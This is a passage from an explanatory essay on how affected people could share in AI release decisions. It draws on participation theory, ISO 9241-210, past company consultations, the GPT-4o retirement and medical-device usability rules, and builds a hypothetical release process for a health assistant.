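Even a perfectly proportional set of statements would not settle whether the company should release its system, but it might reveal an option that was missing from the ballot. A statement on behalf of C would show that its members object more to privileged access than to restrictions. That suggests a fourth option, in which everybody gets the system without its most dangerous functions. If all three groups ranked this option second, it would beat each of the original three by two to one.

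## Being consulted and having a say in the decision

A company could find a release option that every group accepts and still choose a different one. It can learn what people want through surveys and trials, but running them doesn't oblige it to act on the results.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power they give people over the outcome. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on involving citizens in urban renewal. The last column below applies each kind to an AI company.

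| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | The people concerned run the programme | Users own the assistant as a cooperative |
| 7. Delegated power | They hold a majority or a veto on some questions | A patients' panel can block a medical function |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate, and neither can change the result alone | A union and an employer agree how staff will use the assistant |
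| 5. Placation | They get a few seats and can be outvoted | Two users join a release committee of twelve |
| 4. Consultation | They give opinions, with no promise of any effect | A survey before launch |
| 3. Informing | They learn what others have decided | A system card on launch day |
| 2. Therapy | Organisers try to change the participants' attitudes | A workshop to cure illustrators of their fear of AI |
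| 1. Manipulation | Their names lend support to a decision already made | A hand-picked panel that appears only in the press release |

Arnstein called the two lowest rungs of her ladder non-participation and the next three, which include consultation, tokenism. That is harsh on consultation, which can change a decision when the organisers want to learn something. A higher rung also isn't always better. The builder whom the assistant accused of fraud wants a correction and probably doesn't want to help run the company. People can also have a lot of power over one decision and none over another, so it matters which decisions they are involved in.

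Clause 5.3 of ISO 9241-210 names three forms of active involvement: taking part in design, acting as a source of data and evaluating solutions. People who answer interview questions or try out a prototype are on the consultation rung, because the team decides what to do with the results. People whose old conversations are merely analysed don't reach that rung. People who take part in design can reach a higher one. If a nurse and a designer decide together when the assistant should ask for a patient's weight, and neither can overrule the other, they are partners on that question. But nothing in the standard stops the designer from overruling the nurse, and their partnership wouldn't cover the company's decision whether to release the assistant.

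### When unions bargained over computers

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when employers were bringing computers into factories and offices. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, which later negotiated agreements about new systems. In the 1980s, the UTOPIA project brought newspaper graphic workers and researchers together to design tools that would preserve the workers' skills. They tried out their ideas on cardboard mock-ups, like the railway's cardboard ticket machine.

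The methods resemble those in ISO 9241-210, but the Scandinavian workers had the support of a union. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, note that UTOPIA produced a legal agreement that was backed by union authority and did not depend on the employer's goodwill. They argue that North American designers later turned this political project into a design method. A nurse in a design workshop can explain why a proposal is dangerous, and her union can refuse to sign the agreement that introduces it.

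This model would still suit employees whose firm makes them use an AI assistant. It suits the general public less well, because ChatGPT's users have no common employer and cannot strike. Unions also bargain for their members. Newspaper readers were not represented in UTOPIA, and a union of people who use the assistant at work would have little reason to fight for the builder.

### Does the standard give people a say?

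The case for basing deployment decisions on ISO 9241-210 can be set out in four steps:

1. People whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in it.
2. Deployment decisions seriously affect people.
3. The involvement described in the standard gives those people a say.
4. The standard is therefore a suitable template for deployment decisions.

The opening claim is a version of the all-affected principle, limited to serious effects. It has exceptions, such as the investor who has bet on the company's shares, but most people would accept it in some form. Many Americans seem uneasy about leaving the pace of AI to others. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half the voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast. But an opinion about the whole industry doesn't show who should decide about any one product.

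The claim about serious effects is plausible for some decisions and false for others. A slight change in the assistant's tone seriously affects hardly anyone, while a new function for reading medical letters could affect thousands of patients. If a company involved the public in every adjustment, people would soon tire of taking part.

The claim that ISO 9241-210 gives people a say is ambiguous, because "a say" can mean being heard or having power over the decision. The claim is false in the second sense, because no clause lets users stop a release.

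If having a part in deployment decisions means being heard, human-centred design can partly provide that for affected people. A company that followed every recommendation in ISO 9241-210 would hear from many users before it released anything. It would hear less from people who don't use the product, and most of what it heard would be about how the product should work. For affected people to have a part in the deployment decision, their involvement would have to concern that decision itself.

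One defence of the argument is that affected people are owed only a hearing and a justification. This view is reasonable, and probably right for minor effects, but it would need an added requirement that the company explain its decision to people outside, which the standard doesn't include. When people could lose their livelihood or their health, a hearing that the company can ignore seems too little. The argument works only if it starts from the premise that people get a hearing and concludes nothing stronger.

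### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted the public more than the standard requires. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the best-documented experiment. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

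Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.475, although most participants like it. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3% of each group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this by letting the smaller group block a statement. But it protects only the groups that the software finds, so illustrators spread across both groups would have no protection.

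Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules, and kept everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, and the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The models scored about the same on tests of language (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model with the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The public's rules worked, which weakens the excuse that ordinary people's contributions are too vague to use. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the rules for Claude 3.

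The researchers kept control of the agenda. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. They stopped at 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own rules. They also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, since a change of rules could not give the model that ability. Removing it was reasonable in an experiment about training, but the same reasoning would have ruled out a proposal not to release the model.

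In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One of these teams worked on the technique, which Fish and colleagues tested, for choosing representative statements. The grants did not bind OpenAI to any result. OpenAI later ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to compare public opinion with the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests and ranked four possible answers to each. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

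A researcher and several automated methods turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not confirm that OpenAI had understood their views. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority. The public therefore had most influence over defaults that users can change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control", which overstates the public's role, since employees decide whether to accept each proposal.

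Expert consultations have followed the same pattern. In the workshops that preceded PolicyPad, OpenAI or its research partners set the agenda each week, according to Feng and colleagues.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. Unlike the people who ranked answers for OpenAI, these participants had time to hear arguments and question experts. But Meta, like OpenAI, treated the results as advice about chatbot behaviour.

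Companies did the same in 2026. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January, thanks external reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, left open whether outside examiners would have "meaningful authority" to amend the constitution. In September, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and allowed six weeks for public comments, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Under one rule in the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown. The public could comment on that rule, but the draft didn't settle who would decide to shut a model down.

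All these consultations were about how a model should behave, not whether a company should release, delay or withdraw one. Snohomish County, in Washington State, came closer to that question when it invited 40 randomly selected residents to consider how the county should use AI. They met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) wants to go much further, with a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments, but no company has agreed to be bound by such a body.

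Some of the reasons are practical. In *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked in commercial AI labs or studied participation. The interviewees generally thought involving the public was good, but described it as expensive, scattered among separate teams and hard to do for a general-purpose model with no clear context of use. Some worried about exploiting participants, and companies had little incentive to be open about what they did. The result was occasional projects that gave participants no power to decide. The interviews predate most of the consultations above, so the finding about scattered efforts may be out of date, but the finding about power still holds. Public officials can find sharing power just as unfamiliar. Pandey and Saxena quote the director of a public agency for whom it "feels a little foreign".

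### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The public has changed a frontier deployment decision at least once, without any formal process. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). At the GPT-5 launch on 7 August 2025, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.

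Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon gave the model back to paying customers, but not to people with free accounts. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the reversal came within 24 hours, though by other accounts it took days. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. So paying customers could still lose GPT-4o in the middle of the conversations many of them valued it for.

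On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had earlier restored the model because some customers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said that it had since built more warmth and control over tone into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could still use versions of it through the API.

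The 0.1% figure was bound to look small because it was a share of all users, and only paying customers could choose the model. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. On a service with around 800 million weekly users, it could also mean several hundred thousand people. Still, OpenAI had a fair point that running an old model takes computing power and staff, and most customers who could have kept it had moved on.

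In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts about OpenAI's removal of a model, written by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other tasks. One person used it as a partner in a creative business and called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to make demands about rights as posts that did not (27.7% against 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with the strongest language about being forced, 51.6% made such demands, but a sample this small can only suggest a pattern. The way OpenAI removed the model, as well as the loss itself, seems to have angered people.

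Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement (a post could give two reasons). Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, so few people were using the hashtag to plan a move elsewhere.

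Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, above its level in the first protest, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The protesters never had a right that OpenAI had to respect. They had influence in August because OpenAI had surprised paying customers and could easily restore the model. By February, OpenAI had a replacement and a usage figure, and the additional posts made no difference.

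The people who posted were also a small part of those affected. They wrote nearly ten posts each on average, and 6,270 accounts would be about 1% of several hundred thousand remaining users. Neither study includes people who depended on the model but had no account on X or were ashamed of their attachment. Both also leave out people the model had harmed, and their families. In the same month as the first protest, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o, and they had every reason to want the model withdrawn.

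*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional closeness can lead people to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This is a good reason not to treat a protest as proof that a model is good for the people protesting. But a company that discounted the views of everyone attached to a model would give people less say the more dependent its product had made them.

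The decision to retire a model is separate from how a company carries it out. Users may be poor judges of whether GPT-4o was good for them, but they know better than anyone how its sudden disappearance affects them. Two weeks is very little time to rebuild a way of working or to end what feels like a friendship. Lai suggests planned endings, with archives, optional access to old versions or ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new model. A design team following ISO 9241-210 could have found that users needed these before August 2025 by studying how people used the old model, although the company would still have set the retirement date.

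The campaign to save GPT-4o was continuing in October 2026. Some supporters wanted OpenAI to publish the retired model's weights, but not its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI was about to switch off the earliest version in its API, on 23 October. Publishing the weights would let users keep the model permanently, but OpenAI would no longer be able to redirect vulnerable people's sensitive conversations.

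### Consultation that left the decision unchanged

Public agencies have more experience of consulting people about AI, and some are legally required to do it. In an October 2026 study, Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents from three American cases to understand why communities so often take part, have their views recorded and then see the agency carry on as planned.

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool that scores a family's level of risk when somebody calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The county later described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The participants in its records were county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Families whom the tool would score do not appear as participants in any of the documents. In terms of ISO 9241-210,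 the county consulted users and advocates but left out the people with most at stake.

The meetings also covered a narrow range of questions. Presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. Other researchers who spoke to affected families found a deeper objection, that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger to children. The official records don't show that the county considered this objection. An ethical review concentrated on how accurately the tool predicted risk, but even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle whether the county should use poverty in this way.

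Later research found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. The hotline's staff, who could overrule the tool, reduced the gap to 9% by using their own judgement. They had some power over decisions in individual cases, which the families did not have.

In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition got a hearing. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was arguing at council meetings that the police were using a racially biased technology on a mostly Black city, but the council extended the contract. In 2021 the council passed a law requiring a public hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, but the law makes an exception for emergencies,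 which the police define.

Pandey and Saxena call this pattern a "legibility trap". An institution decides in advance what it will record, such as the number of meetings or comments on data security. It then records objections that fit these categories but has no category for a demand not to use the system at all. Keeping better records of the same categories doesn't help. A mild example is Anthropic's removal of statements that a constitution could not put into effect.

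Oakland, California, did better. Its city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. The authors credit four features: a binding power to refuse that existed before any particular consultation, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency that wants the technology, and yearly reviews. But a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police had withheld documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue them.

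The study relies on documents, so it may have missed officials who listened carefully when nobody recorded it. Its four features come from one partial success. Oakland's commission has less power than the phrase "binding power to refuse" suggests, because the council must consider its advice but can reject it. The power to refuse belongs to elected politicians, whom residents can vote out. An AI company has no equivalent, so a copy of the commission inside a company would lack what made the original effective.

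### Objections to sharing the decision

Many people inside AI companies would say that the companies should go no further than consultation. Most members of the public cannot judge whether Astra's safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, and a panel that overruled security specialists on that point could do great damage. But the specialists have no special authority on how much risk hospital patients should bear so that programmers can have a better tool. People can also learn a lot in a short time. Members of the assembly in Snohomish County put in about 25 hours each, more than 1,000 in total. Companies may be too quick to attribute opposition to ignorance. Dai describes a tendency in San Francisco to dismiss opponents of data centres as misinformed.

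Secrecy is a harder problem. If a test reveals a way to break into hospital systems, a company can't share the details with a thousand citizens. A small panel could see the evidence in confidence, as OpenAI's outside assessors do, but its members could not then fully explain their decision to the people they represent. Those people would have to trust the panel instead of the company, which is an improvement only if they helped choose the panel. However, much of what matters to affected people is not secret, such as the retirement date of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could have discussed with anyone.

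When a model gives dangerous advice or something else goes wrong, a company needs the authority to restrict the system at once, without convening an assembly, and answer for it later. But Detroit shows the danger of a loose exception, because an organisation that defines its own emergencies can avoid consultation whenever it likes. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices cross a level fixed in advance. Affected people could help set such limits before an emergency, and the company could then apply them in minutes. Speed is a weaker reason to skip consultation on a release, which a company can usually postpone, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra by several weeks for its own reasons.

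An organised minority could also capture a shared decision. The #keep4o campaign showed that a few thousand determined people can attract a lot of attention, and a competitor or a government could imitate such a campaign with fake accounts. Choosing participants at random makes this much harder, though it leaves small groups such as illustrators with few seats or none. Leaving the decision with the company also risks capture, since its investors and largest customers are well organised and have regular access to its managers.

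The hardest objection to answer concerns people outside the process. Users gain from a powerful coding tool, while patients bear part of the risk that somebody will use it to attack a hospital. If users shared the decision, they might well vote to release the tool earlier than a cautious company would, and more participation would then make patients less safe.

A partial answer is to give people power over the decisions that could harm them most. Users could have a binding say over how a company withdraws a model they depend on, since they suffer most of the harm from a bad withdrawal. Advocates for potential victims could have the power to delay a release that might enable attacks. The power to delay a release is also safer to share than the power to force one, because a company can end a mistaken delay but cannot undo an attack. But a long delay would also keep the model from defenders,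 so any delay would need a time limit and someone with the authority to end it.

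## A release process adapted from the standard

If advocates can delay a release, everyone involved needs to know when they may do so and what evidence counts. ISO 9241-210 specifies neither. Medical device regulators have dealt with part of this problem for years, and newer AI rules deal with another part.

### User tests that can keep a device off the market

A nurse who presses an infusion pump's buttons in the wrong order can kill a patient, so device regulators treat usability as a safety issue. IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify mistakes in use that could cause harm and to evaluate the finished interface against them. The standard is voluntary, but regulators rely on it. Johner Institute's *FDA human factors* lists it among the standards that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises.

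The FDA's 2016 guidance describes a final test in which representative users carry out every critical task with the finished device, its final instructions and roughly the training that real users would get. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in rare cases. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, three participants testing a pump start to flush a line that is still connected to the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused these three and two others who avoided the mistake, so the manufacturer changes the screen and tests it again. The patient does not operate the pump, yet a mistake that would injure the patient counts against the design. ISO 9241-210 has no comparable test for harm to people who don't use the product.

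The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Two groups are distinct if their characteristics or tasks would change how they use the device, so a product for both nurses and patients needs at least 30 people. The FDA doubts that any formula can give the right number, because formulas assume that every participant has the same known chance of meeting each problem. It relied instead on an experiment in which Faulkner (2003) had 60 people use one piece of software and then drew 100 samples of each size from the results:

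| People in the sample | Average share of known problems found | Lowest share found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Testing with fifteen people is a much more dependable way to find problems than testing with five, while another fifteen add little. But these comparisons measure the share of problems found among those that 60 people ran into, which would hardly ever include a rare model failure. The FDA describes the test as mainly qualitative, meant to show why people make mistakes rather than how often.

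Under the guidance, if serious mistakes persist, the manufacturer also has to show that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A plan to correct the design in a later version is not acceptable. An AI company that followed this rule could not launch an assistant with a known, correctable fault and promise to fix it later.

FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but many devices need the agency's authorisation before sale, and the agency can refuse it. Poor results in a user test can therefore stop a release, although the participants have no vote. The agency updated its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) found no fundamental change in what the agency expects from the final test. Research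 Collective's *Revised human factors guidance* lists three changes, none of them to sample size.

Medical device manufacturers don't have to submit a new user test for every change. At a town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained three categories that came into use on 1 August. Replacing the plain screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a touchscreen requires a full report with a new test. Improving an algorithm that spots lesions in the gut, without changing the screen, requires only a short explanation. An AI company should not treat a new model the same way, because it can give people different advice even when the screen stays the same.

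### Impact assessments

Article 27 of the EU AI Act covers more of the people whom a system affects. It requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the risks to each, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The groups include people who never use the software, such as loan applicants. A recital suggests involving representatives of the groups where appropriate, but the article doesn't require it.

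The organisation must notify a public authority of the results but does not have to wait for approval. An unfavourable assessment does not by itself stop deployment, though other parts of the Act let authorities act against dangerous systems.

Article 27 does not bind anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026; AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The amendments also give organisations more leeway with Article 27 assessments, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Even after December 2027, Article 27 will usually not cover a company that offers a general assistant directly to the public, but it will cover a public hospital that uses the assistant to sort emergency patients.

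The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. It recommends consulting affected communities as far as the organisation's own tolerance for risk requires, and giving them a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. Unlike ISO 9241-210, it also includes an explicit decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead, but the organisation makes that decision itself and no community can block it. Pandey and Saxena adapted the title of their study of failed consultations from the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), replacing "manage" with "absorb".

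ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, foreseeable benefits, harms and misuse, and who approves the result. It contains no requirements, but a company that wants certification under the related management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, must carry out impact assessments. Neither document gives affected people the power to refuse a release.

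### Earlier attempts to extend the cycle to AI

Wei Xu and colleagues have done the most to connect human-centred design with the development of AI. Xu and Gao (2023), in *Enabling Human-Centered AI*, pointed out that ISO had no standard for applying human-centred design to AI systems, and proposed their own process. Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, joined the human-centred design cycle to the stages of an AI project, from defining the problem to monitoring the product, and worked out an example for language models. Users and other stakeholders help set the objectives, real users test the model, and the company checks later updates with users. Xu's chapter *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* cites ISO's 2019 process as its basis.

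Making monitoring and tests with real users regular stages goes further than the standard requires. But in the language model example, the deployment stage consists of clear interfaces, explanations, ways to give feedback and monitoring. It doesn't include a decision about whether to release the model, and no test result would prevent the release.

Xu and colleagues insist that humans keep the final authority over a system while it is running. A driver, for example, can override an automated car, but a pedestrian has no such control. In their case study on automated cars, the researchers drew the requirements from published work and interviews with industry experts, and were still bringing in other stakeholders to check them.

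*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* also reports that specialists in human-centred design often join an AI project after the main technical decisions, and that business clients set the requirements instead of the people who will use the product. Two ISO documents could help a company correct this. ISO 9241-220, from 2019, describes how an organisation can make human-centred design part of its routine, with support from top management, and gives assessors a basis for judging how capable the organisation is. According to the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, it also covers strategy and the operation of systems after their introduction. ISO 9241-222, published on 26 June 2026, lets organisations assess themselves, though it does not cover health or safety in detail. Both documents concern the organisation, so a company with excellent results could still release a harmful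 assistant.

### A health assistant that remembers its users

Suppose a company runs a general assistant in Britain, Brazil, India and Kenya and wants to add memory and health guidance. The memory would carry what people say from one conversation to the next. The health guidance would help them decide whether to look after themselves, see a doctor or go to hospital. If a national regulator classifies the health function as a medical device, the company also has to follow that regulator's rules.

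Before deciding anything, the company sets up a panel of twelve. It draws four users by lot, one from each country. Patients' organisations nominate four members, and groups that speak for non-users, such as carers' associations and clinic staff, nominate the other four. The company cannot choose or dismiss the nominees. With eight votes, the panel can delay any stage by up to 60 days, but it cannot force a release. A committee of independent directors may end a delay early or extend it once, and must publish its reasons. Because the directors still belong to the company, the panel can slow a release and make it embarrassing but cannot block it permanently.

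The process has nine steps. The last column shows whether each comes from ISO 9241-210 ("standard"), from one of the precedents ("borrowed") or from neither ("new").

| Step | Who takes part | Document | Evidence that would change the decision | Who answers objections in writing | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision to build | Panel, public | Proposal with alternatives | Existing services already meet the need | Chief executive | Borrowed (NIST); panel new |
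| 2. Context of use | Users, non-users, clinic staff | Description of groups and risks | A group at serious risk that the plan left out | Head of research | Standard; risks to non-users borrowed (Article 27) |
| 3. Requirements | Panel, doctors, patients | Specification with limits | A limit that the company cannot measure or a group cannot accept | Head of product | Standard; limits for each group new |
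| 4. Design | Users from every group | Record of options | A safer option that works as well | Head of design | Standard |
| 5. Testing | Users from every group | Test report | A missed limit | Head of testing | Standard; compulsory user test borrowed (medical devices) |
| 6. Release decision | Panel, directors | Release file with objections and replies | No good reason for a missed limit | Chief executive | Borrowed (medical devices); power to delay new |
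| 7. Staged expansion | Users in random order | Report on each stage | Serious harm, or worse results than among people still waiting | Head of operations | New |
| 8. Monitoring | Users, non-users, clinics | Public log of reports | A dangerous fault, even without an injury | Head of safety | Standard, made compulsory; appeals borrowed (NIST) |
| 9. Withdrawal | Current users, panel | Withdrawal plan | A group with no alternative | Chief executive | New |

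### From the proposal to a design

The company's proposal compares the full plan with three alternatives: health guidance without a memory, links to existing health services, and building nothing. People have six weeks to comment. A Kenyan patients' organisation writes that its members most need help deciding whether a long journey to a clinic is worthwhile. A British organisation points out that the health service already runs a free advice line. The company goes ahead but agrees to direct British users who are unsure to the advice line. The case for building the function would be weak if people in all four countries had easy access to such a service.

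Researchers then interview ten people from each of five user groups in each country: healthy adults, people who take several medicines, parents and carers, people who have difficulty reading, and people with a mental illness. They also interview relatives whom users talk about, people who share a phone with a user, and clinic staff.

Suppose they learn that many families in India and Kenya share one phone. If the memory feature brings up a woman's pregnancy while her husband is using the phone, it could put her in danger if she hasn't told him. The interviews also reveal that users disclose private information about relatives. A woman who asks how to help her addicted brother puts his illness into the company's records without his consent. A study of users alone could easily have missed the effect on him.

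The specification turns these findings into limits:

- In every user group in every country, at least 85% of people facing an emergency choose emergency care.
- No more than 10% of people with a minor complaint choose emergency care, because they would take up time that other patients need.
- People who use the assistant choose the right course more often than people who use their present sources.
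- In tests, nobody who borrows a phone sees the owner's health information.
- The assistant does not store health information about identifiable relatives unless they consent.

A limit of 85% is ambitious, given that people in the trial by Bean and colleagues chose the right course less than half the time, with or without a chatbot. It would still leave up to 15% of emergencies without the right response. The company has to set the numbers before testing starts, because otherwise it could lower them to match the results.

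The designers test three versions over three rounds, with five people from each group in each country. The first stores everything automatically, the second asks before it stores a health detail and keeps it behind a code, and the third has no health memory. Many people who take several medicines prefer the automatic memory because they don't have to repeat their list of medicines, while people who share a phone find it alarming. The version with a code suits most people, but those who have difficulty reading struggle to set it up, so the designers replace the code's digits with pictures. A person with diabetes who wanted the automatic memory can object to the choice, and the head of design has to reply.

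### Testing and the release decision

The company runs two kinds of test with people. In one, adapted from medical device testing, 15 people from each group in each country use the finished product, 300 in all. They respond to an emergency, correct a mistake in the memory, delete a health detail and lend the phone to someone else. Each country needs its own tests because clinical practice, units of measurement and language can affect the results, which is why the FDA wants participants who live in the United States. If several people delete a conversation and wrongly assume that this also deletes the memory, the designers change the wording and repeat the test.

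This test can explain mistakes but is too small to check the percentages, so the company also runs a randomised trial against people's present sources of advice. The number needed in each arm is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who choose correctly in the two arms. The factor 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 45% choose correctly with their current sources and 55% with the assistant, each arm needs about 390 people.

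The arm with the assistant has to be larger because the company also wants a result for each group. With 140 people in a group, it can estimate a rate of 85% to within about six percentage points, so the five groups need 700 people. The comparison arm adds 390, for a total of 1,090 per country and 4,360 across the four countries. Each person works through two scenarios written by doctors, one of which is an emergency.

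Suppose the assistant meets every limit except one. Among Kenyans who have difficulty reading, 70% choose emergency care when they should, well short of the 85% limit, compared with only 55% of the 78 similar people in the comparison arm. The 15-point difference is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Enforcing the limit would withhold something that would probably help people who may live far from a doctor, but the company would break its promise to protect each group if it ignored the limit.

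Under the rule taken from medical devices, the company may miss a limit only if it cannot practicably do better and the benefits outweigh the risk. Its engineers expect that three months' work on spoken Swahili would raise the figure considerably, so the exception doesn't apply. The company also can't exclude only the Kenyan users who have difficulty reading, because it doesn't know who they are. It decides to launch in the other three countries and to offer the function in Kenya through twenty clinics, where staff can help.

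Seven members of the panel vote to delay the launch everywhere until Kenya is ready, one short of the number needed. The company goes ahead with the launch and publishes their objection with the chief executive's reply. Kenyans outside the twenty clinics still have to wait, and some of them might reasonably have preferred the imperfect version. But the rule forces the company to explain why it can't fix the fault first.

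### Expansion, monitoring and withdrawal

The company opens the functions to 10,000 users for four weeks, then to a million for eight weeks, and then to everyone in the three countries. It picks the early users at random from those who want access and compares them with the people still waiting. If none of the 10,000 suffers a particular serious harm, the company can be 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than 3 users in 10,000 over four weeks. If none of the million does, the limit is about 3 in a million over eight weeks. Both figures assume that every case is detected, which is optimistic. Problems with a memory can also develop slowly, so 2,000 volunteers answer questions every month for half a year.

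In the fifth month, a pharmacist reports a near miss. A customer had asked the assistant about a painkiller, and it had approved ibuprofen based on a list of the customer's medicines it had stored in the spring. Since then, a doctor had prescribed the customer a blood thinner, which can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with ibuprofen. The pharmacist is not a user but can report the problem because the form doesn't require an account.

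The company switches off the memory for medicines within a day, under a rule the panel helped write before the launch. It does not wait for an injury or for an estimate of how common the fault is. A note to clause 7.5.6 in the Bureau of Indian Standards text supports this approach, since it describes identifying unsafe behaviour as preferable to registering accidents. The team then re-examines the context of use and finds that people seldom tell the assistant when a prescription changes. It adds a requirement that the assistant confirm the list of medicines before answering any question about them.

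Years later the company may want to close the health function because it costs too much. Maintenance is the last phase that clause 6.1 of the standard tells developers to plan for, and disposal appears only in a passage about costs. The company therefore needs a separate plan for withdrawal. It gives 90 days' notice, lets people download what the assistant has stored, and deletes the rest. Current users vote on how the closure happens, for example all at once or country by country, but not on whether it happens. The result binds the company. If Kenyan users far from a clinic have no other source of advice, the panel can use its power to delay the closure while the company looks for somebody to take over the service. The vote and the notice period don't apply when the company has to switch off something dangerous.

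### How many people and how long

These estimates assume four countries, five user groups, three non-user groups and no participant who takes part twice:

| Work | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 12 on the panel, plus public comments | 2 |
| Context of use | 320 | 3 |
| Requirements | 60, in four workshops | 1 |
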